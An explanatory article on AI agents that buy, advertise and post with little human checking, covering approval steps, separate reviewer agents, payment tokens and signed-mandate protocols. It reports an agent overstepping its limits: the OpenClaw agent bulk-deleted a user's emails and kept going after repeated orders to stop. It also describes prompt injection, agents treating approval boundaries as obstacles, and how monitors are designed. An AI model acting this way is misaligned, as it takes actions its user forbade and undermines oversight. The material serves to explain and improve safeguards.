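# AI agents that shop, buy advertising and post on social media without a person checking each step

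## What these agents are and how much they do unattended

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a payment method, and takes several steps towards a goal. The user is the person or business it acts for. A chatbot asked about running shoes returns a list of shoes, whereas an agent can open a shop's website, pick a size, fill in the address and place the order. Since 2025, companies have released agents that do this for consumers, and related software sets up advertising campaigns and publishes posts from a user's social media accounts.

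Some, but not all, of these agents work without direct oversight. Meta's Muse and OpenAI's dots, two consumer agents launched in September 2026, keep working while the user is away but ask for approval before buying anything. Other agents act without asking, usually because the user has turned off the approval step.

### The loop

There is no agreed definition of an AI agent. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, found vendors using "agent" for everything from a single prompt and response to multi-step customer support. They proposed "computer software systems capable of creating context-specific plans in non-deterministic environments". A web shop is non-deterministic in that the same click can lead to a different price, a sold-out notice or a pop-up, so a script written in advance will break and the software has to plan as it goes.

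OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) describes how one early model worked. Suppose the user's goal is to buy ink for a particular printer, for under $40, by Friday. The software takes a screenshot of the browser and adds it to the model's input (the "observation"). The model then writes out its reasoning about what is on the screen and what it has already tried, and chooses one action, such as clicking on the search box. It outputs the action in a format that ordinary software can carry out (a "tool call"). After the page changes, the software takes a new screenshot, and the process repeats until the model judges that it has finished or that it needs something from the user.

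If the model picks the wrong cartridge early in a loop like this, the wrong cartridge arrives even if every later step goes perfectly. Early reliability also varied between tasks in ways that a user would struggle to predict. In OpenAI's trials of January 2025, the model entered a seven-item grocery list into a to-do app in ten attempts out of ten, but completed a search for a Seattle townhouse with a budget and a few other requirements in only three. It found a London concert hall to rent in eight attempts out of ten when the prompt spelled out the hours and pointed to the site's filters, and in three out of ten when it did not. On WebArena, a test on imitation shopping and forum sites, the model scored 58%, compared with 78% for people. These numbers are old, and by July 2025 OpenAI's next agent had already beaten a newer version of the model on that test.

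The loop can run without a person, so the provider and the user decide whether anyone checks the agent's actions. OpenAI trained the model to ask before it submitted an order or sent an email. This is an approval step, a point at which the agent must stop until the user says yes to a specific action. But in one of OpenAI's demonstrations of the same model, on a test of general computer use, the prompt grants it full authority and includes the sentence "I won't be watching so please don't ask for confirmation."

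### Two ways to reach a shop or a social network

An agent can operate a website as a person would, by reading the screen and using a virtual mouse and keyboard. Or it can call a programming interface (an API), a set of commands a company publishes so software can use its service directly.

An agent that uses a browser can work on almost any site, including sites whose owners have done nothing to prepare for agents. However, the model has to interpret pages designed for people. It also reads whatever else is on the page, which exposes it to prompt injection, where an agent wrongly treats text on a page or in a message as an instruction from its user. Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, noted that some retailers and service providers ban AI agents from their platforms.

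An agent that uses an API can't misread a button, but it can do only what the API supports. The checkout that OpenAI added to ChatGPT in September 2025 used an API. According to OpenAI's *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025), ChatGPT sent the order details to the merchant's system in an agreed format, and the merchant accepted or declined the order, took the payment and shipped the goods. At launch, the checkout could handle only one item per order.

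Many agents use both browsers and APIs. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) lists the agent's tools as a visual browser, a text-only browser, a command line and direct API access. The model chose between them as it worked, so it could read a calendar through an API and then switch to a website. Its connections to apps such as Gmail were read-only, and to act in those services it needed the user to log in through the browser.

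### What older automation already did

Unattended buying, advertising and posting are all older than language models. A subscription sends the same razor blades every month until the customer cancels. A scheduling tool publishes, at nine on Tuesday, the text that somebody wrote on Monday. Automatic ad bidding is the most impressive of the older systems: it sets a price for each advertising slot, far faster than a person could, in order to win as many conversions as possible within a budget. (A conversion is the result an advertiser pays for, such as a sale or a sign-up.)

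Older automated systems also run without a person, but they follow a fixed rule or adjust one number, and the user knows at the outset what kind of thing they will do. An agent interprets an open request. If told to "keep the office in coffee", it must decide how much to buy, from whom, and whether to switch brands if the price rises. Mitchell and colleagues describe the difference in terms of actions that no developer defined beforehand. One permission can therefore cover acts that the user never pictured when giving it, which is a good reason to care about when the agent must ask for approval.

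In practice, the line between agents and older automation is not always clear. ChatGPT agent could repeat a finished task on a schedule, such as a report every Monday morning, and an agent that runs an ad campaign may well leave the bidding to the platform's older software.

### Four degrees of human involvement

Mitchell and colleagues rank AI systems by how much of the program the model controls. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the highest, the model writes and runs new code. One level below that is the "multi-step agent", where people decide which functions exist and the model decides which to use, when and how. Mitchell and colleagues argue that risk to people rises as users give up more control, and that developers should not build systems at the highest level.

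That scale is useful to engineers, but it leaves out what a shopper most wants to know, which is how much a person checks. ChatGPT agent could run code, which puts it at or near the top, yet it still had to ask before making a purchase. A second scale measures this checking in four degrees, which the table applies to an imaginary bicycle shop whose owner uses an agent. An "action" here means something that affects the outside world, such as an order or a published post, rather than every click, because an agent that asked before each click would save no time.

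| Degree | A purchase | An ad | A post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | The owner approves each message to a supplier and each order | The owner approves each new ad and each later change to it | The owner reads and releases every post and reply |
| Approval of sensitive actions only | The agent writes to suppliers for quotes alone, but asks before it pays | The agent rewords and pauses ads alone, but asks before it raises the budget | The agent answers questions about opening hours alone, but asks before it replies to a complaint |
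| Standing authorisation within limits | The agent may reorder inner tubes from two named suppliers, up to $200 a month | The agent may spend up to $50 a day on ads until the end of the month | The agent may announce new stock once a day, with no mention of competitors |
| Review afterwards or not at all | The agent buys what it judges the shop needs, and the owner may read the card statement | The agent runs the ad account, and the owner may look at the results | The agent posts and replies, and the owner sees it when the customers do |

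A real product rarely fits in one row. OpenAI's dots, for example, need more approval for purchases than for other work. Steele reported that when a dot buys something through ChatGPT Wallet, OpenAI's payment feature for agents, the user reviews the items and the total, picks a card and approves with a face or fingerprint scan. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) promises a security check of this kind for every purchase. Dots can do more of their other work without approval, but Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse*, listed changing a password, permanently deleting data and installing software among the actions that require it. Users can also add their own rules. In one of OpenAI's examples, a dot notices that a TV the user bought is now $300 cheaper and looks up the store's price-match policy unprompted, then waits for approval before starting a refund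 request.

Press and company descriptions of the same product can seem to contradict each other because the amount of supervision depends on the task. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI is testing Dots personal agents*, wrote that dots can work "without any supervision or assistance". That is reasonable for a dot comparing internet providers overnight but wrong for one paying for something.

Standing authorisation means permission given in advance for a class of actions, usually with limits on amount, place or time. For purchases in ChatGPT, it has been announced but is not yet available. When OpenAI launched its first checkout, Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI rolls out ‘instant’ purchases directly from ChatGPT*, could easily imagine a future in which users let the software buy without checking back. In November 2026, OpenAI told customers that it expected them to be able to delegate more over time, implying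 that standing authorisation for purchases was not yet available. OpenAI does offer something similar for other actions, and in its *ChatGPT release notes* it invites users to define what a dot can do on its own.

The clearest example of the last degree is the "full access" mode in OpenAI's ChatGPT desktop app, though it involves files and commands rather than shopping. Users who choose this mode let the software edit any file on the computer and run commands with a network connection, without approval. OpenAI warns that this significantly increases the risk of data loss and leaks. An agent with that much freedom could in principle also reach a shop or an ad account if the user's logins are on the machine.

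The same app has a setting in between, in which ChatGPT itself reviews requests for extra access. Muse has a similar check. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse*, a separate "Sentinel" agent must approve anything that Muse sends to the internet, and it brings in the person when needed. Such checks may well catch errors, but software does the checking, and no human has seen an action that only the Sentinel has approved. Muse also keeps an audit trail of the agent's actions, which helps to the extent that somebody reads it afterwards.

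Even the strictest oversight can leave some of an agent's choices unchecked. A user who approves a basket sees the items and the total, but not necessarily which sellers the agent passed over or why.

### From Operator to dots

OpenAI released its first browser agent, Operator, on 23 January 2025 to Pro subscribers in the United States. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) explained that users would type in passwords and card details themselves, confirm orders and emails, and watch the agent work on sensitive sites such as email. Operator also declined bank transfers. On 17 July 2025 OpenAI made it part of ChatGPT agent, which was also available on the cheaper Plus and Team plans and kept most of these rules.

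Instant Checkout followed on 29 September 2025. It let users in the United States buy from Etsy sellers inside the chat, and more than a million Shopify merchants were to be added later. OpenAI called it a first step towards "agentic commerce". The Stack's *OpenAI launches shopping inside ChatGPT* called that label premature, since a person still found the product and clicked "buy". This seems right, because Instant Checkout was closer to an AI-assisted purchase, which a person completes after using AI to search or compare, than to an agent-completed purchase, in which the agent places the order.

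Instant Checkout lasted about five months. Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce* dates its removal to 4 March 2026. Later that month, OpenAI's *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026) said that the first version had lacked flexibility, and that OpenAI would let merchants use their own checkouts while it concentrated on helping people find products. Mishra (2026), citing CNBC, reported that retailers would build apps inside ChatGPT and that shoppers would go to the retailer's own site. Modern Retail's *What went wrong with ChatGPT’s Instant Checkout* (2026) attributed the change to "lackluster results". Both explanations can be true, but they provide little evidence about whether people will let agents buy unattended, because Instant Checkout never offered that.

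Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer working outside the large companies, published the first version of OpenClaw in November 2025, and the project took its present name in January 2026. It is open-source software that people run on their own computers and instruct through messaging apps such as WhatsApp, and it acts through whatever accounts they connect. Because anyone who installs it can change the code and decide how many approval steps to include, general statements about how much OpenClaw does unattended are nearly meaningless.

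The large companies then moved towards agents that keep running. ChatGPT Work, which OpenAI introduced on 9 July 2026, runs longer tasks on a schedule or when something changes, and asks the user to approve important actions. Meta launched Muse in the United States on 8 September. It keeps working after the user closes the app, and asks for approval before sending an email or making a purchase. OpenAI released dots on 29 September to Pro and Business Premium subscribers, though not yet to Pro subscribers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. Dots had no wallet at launch. OpenAI released ChatGPT Wallet on 13 November to Pro subscribers in the United States.

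On 2 December 2026 OpenAI extended dots to Plus subscribers worldwide and opened them to the European countries it had left out (*Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*). Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, treated the move as competition with Meta. The wallet is less widely available than the agent. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*, reported that Plus and Pro subscribers in the United States can use it, and that they approve the purchases their dots make. Unlike with Operator, they don't have to sit at the screen or type in a card number.

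## How an agent gets permission to act

An agent that asks before buying must detect when it is about to make a purchase, stop, and contact the user. The simplest approach is to tell the model to ask and rely on it to do so. Meta designed Muse to depend less on the model and gave this job to a separate agent, Sentinel.

### One action in Muse

Each Muse user has a virtual machine, a simulated computer in Meta's cloud that other users' agents can't get into. Meta calls it Muse Secure VM. The user's agent runs there with its own browser, and the machine also stores the user's data and logins.

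Suppose a user asks Muse to lower an internet bill. Muse reads the recent bills, finds a cheaper offer from a rival, drafts an email to the provider and proposes to send it. The proposal goes to Sentinel, which runs on the same machine but which Muse can't override. SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts its ‘secure by design’ personal AI agent Muse* (2026) reports that Sentinel looks for a policy that already authorises the action, and notifies the user if it finds none. Sentinel can also block an action outright, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*. Muse has to check with the user before sending any email, so it sends this one only if the user approves. The action also enters the audit trail, which Meta says covers both planned and completed actions.

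Sentinel contacts the user directly. If the model passed the question on, the user would see only the model's description of the action, and Sentinel would have to rely on the model's report of the answer. Either could be wrong if the model had misread something or a prompt injection had changed what it was trying to do. The problem exists even without an attacker. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI handles this in its coding agent, Codex. It argues that an agent optimised to finish the user's task is under pressure to treat an approval boundary as one more obstacle. Microsoft similarly warns businesses that a control within the agent's reach is "just one tool call away from being bypassed".

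Sentinel allows any action that matches a permission, so an agent with permission to email the provider can still send a foolish email. The published accounts of Sentinel come largely from Meta, and they describe its design but not how often it fails.

Axios reported that a Muse user can limit a permission to a particular task, service, transaction or period of time, and can allow reading without allowing writing. With email, for example, the user chooses whether Muse can only read messages or also send them. Reading and writing should have separate permissions because mistakes in them have different consequences. If Muse misreads a bill, it may give the user bad advice, but it hasn't sent anything to anyone else. If it mistakenly sends the provider a cancellation, the user may lose the service. An agent also reads far more often than it writes, so having to ask permission before every read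 would make it nearly useless.

None of this restricts Meta itself. David Singleton, a Meta vice president, told Wired that the company could technically look inside a user's machine, though its policies forbid this. The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates* pointed out that Meta could revoke such commitments. In September, Meta said that a "Confidential VM", planned for later in the year, would encrypt the machine with a key only the user holds.

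### What dots can do alone

OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) lists "a separate check before dots act", alongside the rules that users can add. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* describes approvals as one of several controls, together with built-in safeguards and limits on what a dot can access. The user can also pause a dot at any time, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*.

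Much of the work that dots do in the background is reading. In OpenAI's examples, a dot notices an unexpected rise in an internet bill and looks for a better deal, or watches several websites for apartments that fit the user's budget. The actions that need approval mostly involve money, access to accounts, or changes that are hard to undo. They include password changes, permanent deletions, software installations and every purchase through ChatGPT Wallet. OpenAI also says a dot that spots a scheduling conflict at a volunteer event can "help rearrange shifts". This could mean anything from suggesting a new rota to messaging the volunteers, so it is harder to tell whether the dot would need approval.

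Since 2 December 2026, dots have also been able to sign in to websites. They can use logins saved in ChatGPT's own password manager or in 1Password (Ortiz, *Dots opens up*, 2026). The user has to approve the sign-in. The dot then stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears the cookies, according to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026). With 1Password, the model never sees the password, but this doesn't limit what the dot can do in the account. A user who approves a sign-in to check one order also gives the dot access to everything else in that account, although the rules for purchases and other sensitive actions still apply.

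Users of Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent, can give it standing authorisation by choosing to always allow actions on a particular site. Claude still has to ask before downloading a file, entering potentially sensitive information or granting an authorisation, and Anthropic warns that the agent may take unintended actions elsewhere on the site.

OpenAI offers a split like Muse's for apps connected to ChatGPT. With "Always ask", ChatGPT requests approval before it reads information or changes anything. With "Allow read actions", it can read without asking. The defaults for messages are stricter. When OpenAI connected its desktop app to Apple Messages in August 2026, it set the app to ask the user to approve both the text and the recipients before sending.

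### OpenClaw and a deleted inbox

With OpenClaw, the user has to make most of these decisions. According to its documentation, the user can hide a tool from the model until it is needed, require approval before a plugin takes a particular action, or require approval for commands on the computer. Commands on a saved allowlist can run without an approval request. Depending on how carefully the user chooses these settings, OpenClaw can be stricter than Muse or able to do almost anything.

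OpenAI runs persistent agents of this type internally, but with safeguards that few people will set up in full at home: a sandbox (a closed environment that limits what the agents can reach), automatic review, monitoring and a separate identity for each agent.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, connected the AI agent OpenClaw to her email. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The same workflow had gone well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger and triggered compaction, in which the software compresses the earlier part of a long session because the model can handle only so much text at once. Yue said her instruction was lost during compaction. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, republished her account.

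The agent began moving old emails to the trash in bulk. Screenshots show that Yue asked what it was doing at 6:00 pm, told it not to do that at 6:01, and wrote "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, while the commands kept running. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her Mac mini.

Accounts of the damage differ. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) records hundreds of deleted emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* refers only to an attempt to delete them. Axios wrote that the agent deleted files from Yue's Mac, but her own posts are about emails. The cause isn't fully settled either. In replies quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue said she had already removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find, but might have missed one.

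Yue gave her approval requirement and her orders to stop in the conversation, and nothing outside the model enforced them. An approval rule in OpenClaw's settings would have survived compaction, which shortens only the conversation. Her earlier success with the small inbox was weak evidence that the approval instruction would hold, because it had not yet been through compaction.

A separate check helps only if its rules cover the action that needs checking. Meta's standard examples of sensitive actions are sending an email and making a purchase. OpenAI's list includes permanent deletion, but moving an email to the trash is often reversible, so a rule about permanent deletion might not have stopped Yue's agent.

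### Approval by reflex

People who see too many approval requests stop reading them, so requiring approval for more actions after a case like Yue's may not help. Meta's executives told Axios that they designed Muse with this in mind, so it can go ahead with lower-risk tasks that the user has already authorised.

The best measurements of how users handle permission requests come from programming. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally let the model read files freely but asked the user before changing a file, running a command or using the network. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users approved about 93% of these requests, and that they paid less attention to each one as the number grew. The drop in attention appeared within weeks of launch.

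The 93% figure is weaker evidence of inattention than it looks, because an attentive person would also approve 93 of every 100 requests if 93 of them were harmless. A better test would mix some harmful requests in with the ordinary ones and count how many of the harmful ones people approve.

Figures from OpenAI help explain why attention drifts. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex inside the company. The agent's sandbox contained 9,280 of them, which needed no approval. In manual mode, each of the other 720 would have interrupted a user. Instead, an AI agent acting as an automatic reviewer examined them and refused seven. A person doing the same job would have read about a hundred acceptable requests for each one they refused.

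Trębacz and colleagues also describe what users do when approval requests annoy them. Some switch to full access, which removes the limits. Others write very broad rules. A sizable minority inside OpenAI, for example, had allowed every command that begins with "python", which can start a program that does practically anything. Others approve commands they don't understand. Frequent requests can therefore leave an agent with more freedom than a few well-chosen ones would.

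Both companies responded by having their agents ask for permission less often. Anthropic put Claude Code in a sandbox where it could work without interruption, which cut permission requests by 84%. With OpenAI's automatic reviewer, Codex stops for a person's approval about 200 times less often than in manual mode. Some errors still get through. Anthropic's automatic mode for Claude Code catches about 83% of "overeager" actions before they happen.

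There seems to be no comparable figure for shopping or posting, and it is unclear how far the coding results apply. Approvals for shopping should be more reliable, because a request to pay $38 for a printer cartridge is much easier to judge than a line of code, and most people don't buy things hundreds of times a day. Social media may be closer to coding, because an agent that drafts replies to every comment on a busy shop's page could leave the owner with a long queue of nearly identical requests, most of them fine.

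Companies could also ask for approval too rarely. A user who approves only the final payment won't catch an agent that has already sent the wrong address to three hotels. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, favours human confirmation for high-stakes or irreversible actions. But its *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) also raises the concern that requests people click through passively may create an "illusion of oversight".

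### The Agents Rule of Two

If people will read only a limited number of requests carefully, developers have to decide which ones matter most. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a way to do this for the dangers that come from prompt injection. It considers three properties that an agent may have:

- A: it processes material from sources that it can't trust, such as web pages or emails from strangers.
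- B: it has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- C: it can change something or communicate with the outside world.

Under the rule, an agent may have any two of these properties in one session without supervision. If it needs all three, a person must approve its actions, or the developer must provide another reliable check. A new session starts without the earlier text in the model's context.

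The reasoning is that an attack can succeed only if untrusted material reaches the agent, the agent has something worth stealing or misusing, and the agent is able to act. Removing any one of these conditions stops the attack, even if the untrusted material misleads the model. Meta's examples show what is lost by removing a condition.

| Agent | Property limited | How the developer limits it |
|---|---|---|
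| Travel assistant | C, acting | A person confirms every reservation or deposit, and the agent visits only web addresses from trusted sources |
| Web research assistant | B, private data | The browser runs in a sandbox without the user's logged-in sessions |
| Internal coding agent | A, untrusted material | The software filters sources according to who wrote them |

Meta's rule builds on Willison's "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and external communication, which is mainly about data theft. Meta broadened the third property to include changing things, so the rule also covers an agent that buys something or deletes a file because of a malicious page.

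A general shopping agent has all three properties. It reads pages written by strangers, has access to the user's accounts and places orders, so under the rule it needs an approval step at the checkout or something equally reliable. The bicycle shop's agent may reorder inner tubes from two named suppliers. If it gets its prices only from those suppliers' systems, and the owner has good reason to trust them, it arguably lacks property A and could order without asking. If it starts searching the open web for cheaper tubes, it has property A again. Similarly, a social media agent that announces new stock from the shop's own inventory is much safer to run without supervision than one that also reads and answers comments from the public.

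The rule would matter less if models could reliably resist prompt injection. In October 2025, Meta called prompt injection a "fundamental, unsolved weakness" of all large language models. Resistance has since improved. Anthropic reported that single attacks on its model Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time in one benchmark, but the rate rose to 5–6% when attackers could adapt and try a hundred times. An agent that browses all day may well face many attempts.

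Meta also describes the rule's limits. It doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes, and Yue's case seems to have been one, since nobody attacked her agent. It doesn't help if the person approves without looking, and it is awkward for agents that run in the background, where waiting for a person defeats the purpose. Meta wrote that it would research whether oversight agents could do some of the approving, and Sentinel, which Meta describes as an agent, looks like a step in that direction. The rule doesn't answer the difficult question of whether an automatic check is reliable enough to replace a person.

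### What developers disclose about safeguards

People choosing between agents often can't find out which actions need approval or whether anybody has tested the safeguards, because that information isn't public. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined 30 prominent agents as they stood on 31 December 2025. They looked for eight kinds of safety information about each agent, such as its guardrails, its evaluations and any testing by outsiders. Of the 240 entries, 135 were empty. The share of empty entries was 66% for business agents, 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat agents.

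Developers of 25 of the 30 agents disclosed no results from internal safety tests, and for 23 there was no information about third-party testing. Only four agents had a system card of their own, a document in which a developer reports on risks and tests. These gaps matter because a test of the underlying model doesn't show how the model behaves once it has tools, stored logins and approval rules. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields, while Manus and Moonshot AI's agent each had information in only one.

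Staufer and colleagues found that browser agents tended to ask for approval only before high-risk steps such as logging in and paying. Perplexity's Comet was an exception, with no approval steps once the user had given it a task. HubSpot's business agents required approval by default, but could run without it when triggered by an event such as a database change. According to the AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry, ChatGPT agent needed the user's input to check out a basket, but in some other cases it could go ahead if it asked for feedback and got no reply.

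Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents they studied. They found none for four others, including IBM's watsonx and Alibaba's MobileAgent, even though those agents could run on their own. On some business platforms, customers can't stop one agent without stopping all of them.

An empty entry doesn't prove that a safeguard is missing. Staufer and colleagues relied on public information and correspondence, and didn't test how the agents behaved. They gave every company four weeks to correct the record, but received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents. The index predates Muse and dots, whose developers have described their approval rules in more detail than many of the companies in the index had.

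## How an agent pays, and how shops and banks recognise it

Giving an agent the user's card number is risky because the agent reads web pages written by strangers, and a prompt injection in one of them could lead it to type the number into the wrong site. The wallets that OpenAI and Stripe have built for agents therefore use payment tokens, which are substitute card numbers that let an agent pay without seeing the real one. Both wallets also ask the user to approve each purchase. Google, Visa and Mastercard have published protocols for purchases that nobody approves individually, but in ChatGPT such purchases are still only planned.

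The shop has to cooperate too. Many retailers and banks try to keep automated visitors out, and an agent that logs in with its user's password is hard to tell apart from the user.

### A purchase through ChatGPT Wallet

OpenAI's launch video for ChatGPT Wallet, released on 13 November 2026, follows a dot called Rufus as it buys a present. Park (2026), in *OpenAI, 에이전트가 실제 카드번호 없이 결제하는 ChatGPT Wallet 출시*, a guide on a Korean developers' forum, describes the video and adds details from OpenAI's terms and help pages. The purchase goes like this:

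1. The user adds a card once, by asking the dot or through the settings. The card details go into a separate form rather than the chat. A payment processor receives them, and OpenAI gets only a tokenised version and limited information such as the last four digits. The bank that issued the card may ask for a code or for approval in its own app.
2. The user asks Rufus for a gift and gives a budget of about $100. The dot suggests a herb gift set for $59.97 before tax, and the user agrees.
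3. The dot goes to the shop's website in its own browser and prepares the order up to the point of payment.
4. The user sees an approval screen with the shop, the item, the total of $66.30, the delivery details, the chosen card and the terms of any repeat payments.
5. The user presses "Approve" and passes a face or fingerprint check. If the device doesn't support this, a link or QR code moves the approval to the user's phone.
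6. The card network issues a payment token with its own number, expiry date and security code. The dot enters these in the shop's ordinary checkout, and the charge goes to the real card.
7. The dot reports that it has placed the order, and the approval stays on file as a record of what the user allowed.

The dot searches and fills in forms on its own, but it needs a person's approval to pay. That approval covers only what the screen showed. If an important detail such as the price changes before payment, OpenAI's terms require a new approval.

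The wallet accepts credit cards issued in the United States, but not debit cards or virtual cards. Because the token has its own number, the last four digits on the receipt may not match the user's card. Anyone who looks up an order by card number, say to return something, may not find it.

The shop remains the seller and handles cancellations and refunds. The card's issuer handles disputes, and the user keeps the card's usual rewards and protections. OpenAI charged merchants a small fee on purchases through Instant Checkout, its earlier payment feature. According to CNBC, cited in *OpenAI’s ChatGPT Wallet lets its AI agents shop without seeing your card* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI isn't taking a cut of wallet purchases for now.

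A payment token protects the user's card number but little else. If a malicious page tricks the agent into revealing the token, the thief gets a number issued for one purchase, not the real card number. The token doesn't stop the agent from choosing a bad product or a fraudulent shop. The user might catch those mistakes on the approval screen, although a convincing fake shop would probably look fine there too.

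### Stripe's Link

Muse can pay through Link, a consumer wallet with over 300 million users, owned by the payments company Stripe. Users in the United States connect their Link account to Muse. At the million or more businesses that accept Link, Muse pays with a method the user has saved in Link. Everywhere else, Link issues a single-use virtual card that covers only the approved purchase. The user approves every total in the chat, and Muse never receives the underlying payment details. Stripe says Link's wallet for agents also helps power payments for two other agents, Grok Bot and Instinct.

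ChatGPT Wallet and Stripe's Link both let an agent shop around by itself but require the user's approval before it pays. OpenAI requires a face scan, a fingerprint or a similar check every time, whereas Stripe describes only the user approving the total in the chat. The biometric check helps if a child or a thief has picked up an unlocked phone, but it doesn't make the owner read the screen more carefully.

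OpenAI says its wallet is the first that both lets agents pay without access to the real card details and requires a security check for every purchase. Link already hid the card details from Muse and asked about each purchase, so whether OpenAI's wallet is the first depends on what counts as a security check.

### Paying with nobody present

OpenAI doesn't intend to require approval for every purchase forever. In a statement quoted by Steele, it described a future standing authorisation that would let users approve purchases in advance, within limits on spending, product type or time period. OpenAI also promises "enhanced safeguards" that build on the biometric checks and authorisation records, but it has given no date.

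The idea predates the wallet. Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* described a deal under which users would set spending caps, restrict an agent to certain merchants and decide which payments needed approval. Visa would handle fraud detection, chargebacks and refunds. The companies also imagined coding agents that buy their own computing power within a user's limits. Neither company knew yet exactly what users would see.

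Another approach is to restrict how much money the agent can reach. Robinhood, a brokerage, offers accounts for agents with separate funds, limits and a kill switch, according to American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*. The agent can then lose roughly no more than the customer put in.

Limits set in advance make it harder for a shop to tell whether a person agreed to an order. A fingerprint scan at checkout gives the shop fresh evidence that someone wants the item. If software places the order days after the user set the limits, the shop has only the software's unverified claim that the user agreed.

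Digital signatures can provide better evidence. The signer uses a secret key to compute a code, called the signature, from a document. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that document. If somebody changes "$150" to "$1,500" afterwards, the signature no longer matches. The four best-known protocols for agent payments use signatures in different ways, and not all of them record what the user wanted.

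**The Agentic Commerce Protocol**, which OpenAI developed with Stripe, carried the orders for Instant Checkout. It works through the shop's own payment processor. Under OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec*, the processor issues a single-use token with a maximum amount and an expiry date, and OpenAI passes it to the shop with the order. OpenAI signs its messages to the shop, but the user signs nothing. The shop can therefore check that the order came from OpenAI and that the token covers it, but it has to trust OpenAI about what the user said. This mattered little in Instant Checkout because users confirmed each order themselves.

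Payment inside the chat still exists on a small scale. OpenAI's *Checkout API reference* describes it as a beta for selected marketplaces and recommends that other developers send shoppers to their own sites to pay. ChatGPT Wallet's agent instead fills in the shop's normal checkout page, so the shop doesn't have to adopt any protocol.

**Google's Agent Payments Protocol** (AP2), published in September 2025, is built around mandates. A mandate is a signed digital record of what the user authorised an agent to buy and under what limits. The first version of AP2 has three types:

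- An intent mandate is for purchases made while the user is away. The user signs the limits in advance, such as the kind of product, the price and an expiry date. The mandate also includes the agent's restatement of the request, which preserves how the agent understood it.
- A cart mandate is for purchases made while the user is there. The shop signs the exact basket and price, and then the user signs them too.
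- A payment mandate goes to the card network and the bank. It shows that an agent was involved and whether the user was present, which helps them judge the risk of fraud.

An intent mandate lets a shop check that a particular user signed the limits in it and that the order fits them. If the shop is still unsure, it can ask for the user to come back and confirm. More than 60 companies backed AP2 when Google announced it, which shows that they were interested but doesn't show whether their customers were letting agents buy things unattended.

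**Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol**, from October 2025, deals mainly with the agent's identity. The agent signs its requests to the shop's website, and the shop checks the signature against a public key in a directory that Visa maintains. The signature works only for that website and for a short time, so an impostor can't copy it and use it elsewhere. It also shows whether the agent is browsing or paying. The agent can also send information that helps the shop recognise a returning customer. The shop can confirm from the signature that Visa has approved the agent, but it doesn't get a signed list of the user's limits.

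Mastercard developed **Verifiable Intent** with Google and published it in March 2026. It links several signatures in a chain. The card's issuer, or another company that vouches for the user, signs a statement connecting the user to a key. The user signs the limits and names the agent that may act within them. The agent then signs the particular purchase. A shop can follow the chain from the order back to a real cardholder. Each party sees only the part it needs, so the shop can check the order without receiving everything the bank knows.

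| Protocol | Who signs what | What the shop can check | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | OpenAI signs its messages to the shop | The order came from OpenAI, and the token covers the amount | Carried Instant Checkout until March 2026, with the user confirming each order |
| Agent Payments Protocol | The user signs limits or a basket, and the shop signs the basket | The order fits what the user signed | Public specification, extent of use unclear |
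| Trusted Agent Protocol | The agent signs its requests | Visa has approved the agent, and the request is recent and meant for this shop | Public specification, extent of use unclear |
| Verifiable Intent | The issuer vouches for the user, the user signs limits, and the agent signs the purchase | An identified cardholder gave this agent authority for this order | Public specification, extent of use unclear |

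The protocols can work together. A shop could use Visa's protocol to decide whether to let an agent in, and a mandate to decide whether to accept its order. Even with these protocols, ChatGPT Wallet and Muse's purchases through Link still have an approval step.

### The wrong running shoes

An invented example shows a mistake that a mandate does not prevent. On Monday, a user signs a mandate for one pair of running shoes at up to $150, including delivery, within seven days. On Thursday, the agent finds a well-reviewed pair for $140. It looks for the user's size in old emails and orders a size 10 because it finds a previous order in that size, but that order was a present for a brother, and the user wears size 9.

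The shop's software confirms that the user's signature is genuine, the agent is the one named in the mandate, the product is a pair of running shoes, the price is under $150, and the mandate hasn't expired. The user's bank accepts the payment token, but the shoes that arrive on Saturday don't fit.

The protocol has worked as designed. A mandate verifies that the agent was authorised to buy, but not that it bought sensibly. This mandate would have stopped the agent from spending $400, ordering a handbag or buying shoes on the ninth day. It would also have stopped a dishonest shop from claiming that the user had agreed to two pairs. These protections are worthwhile, but they only apply when someone breaks the limits, and the agent stayed within them.

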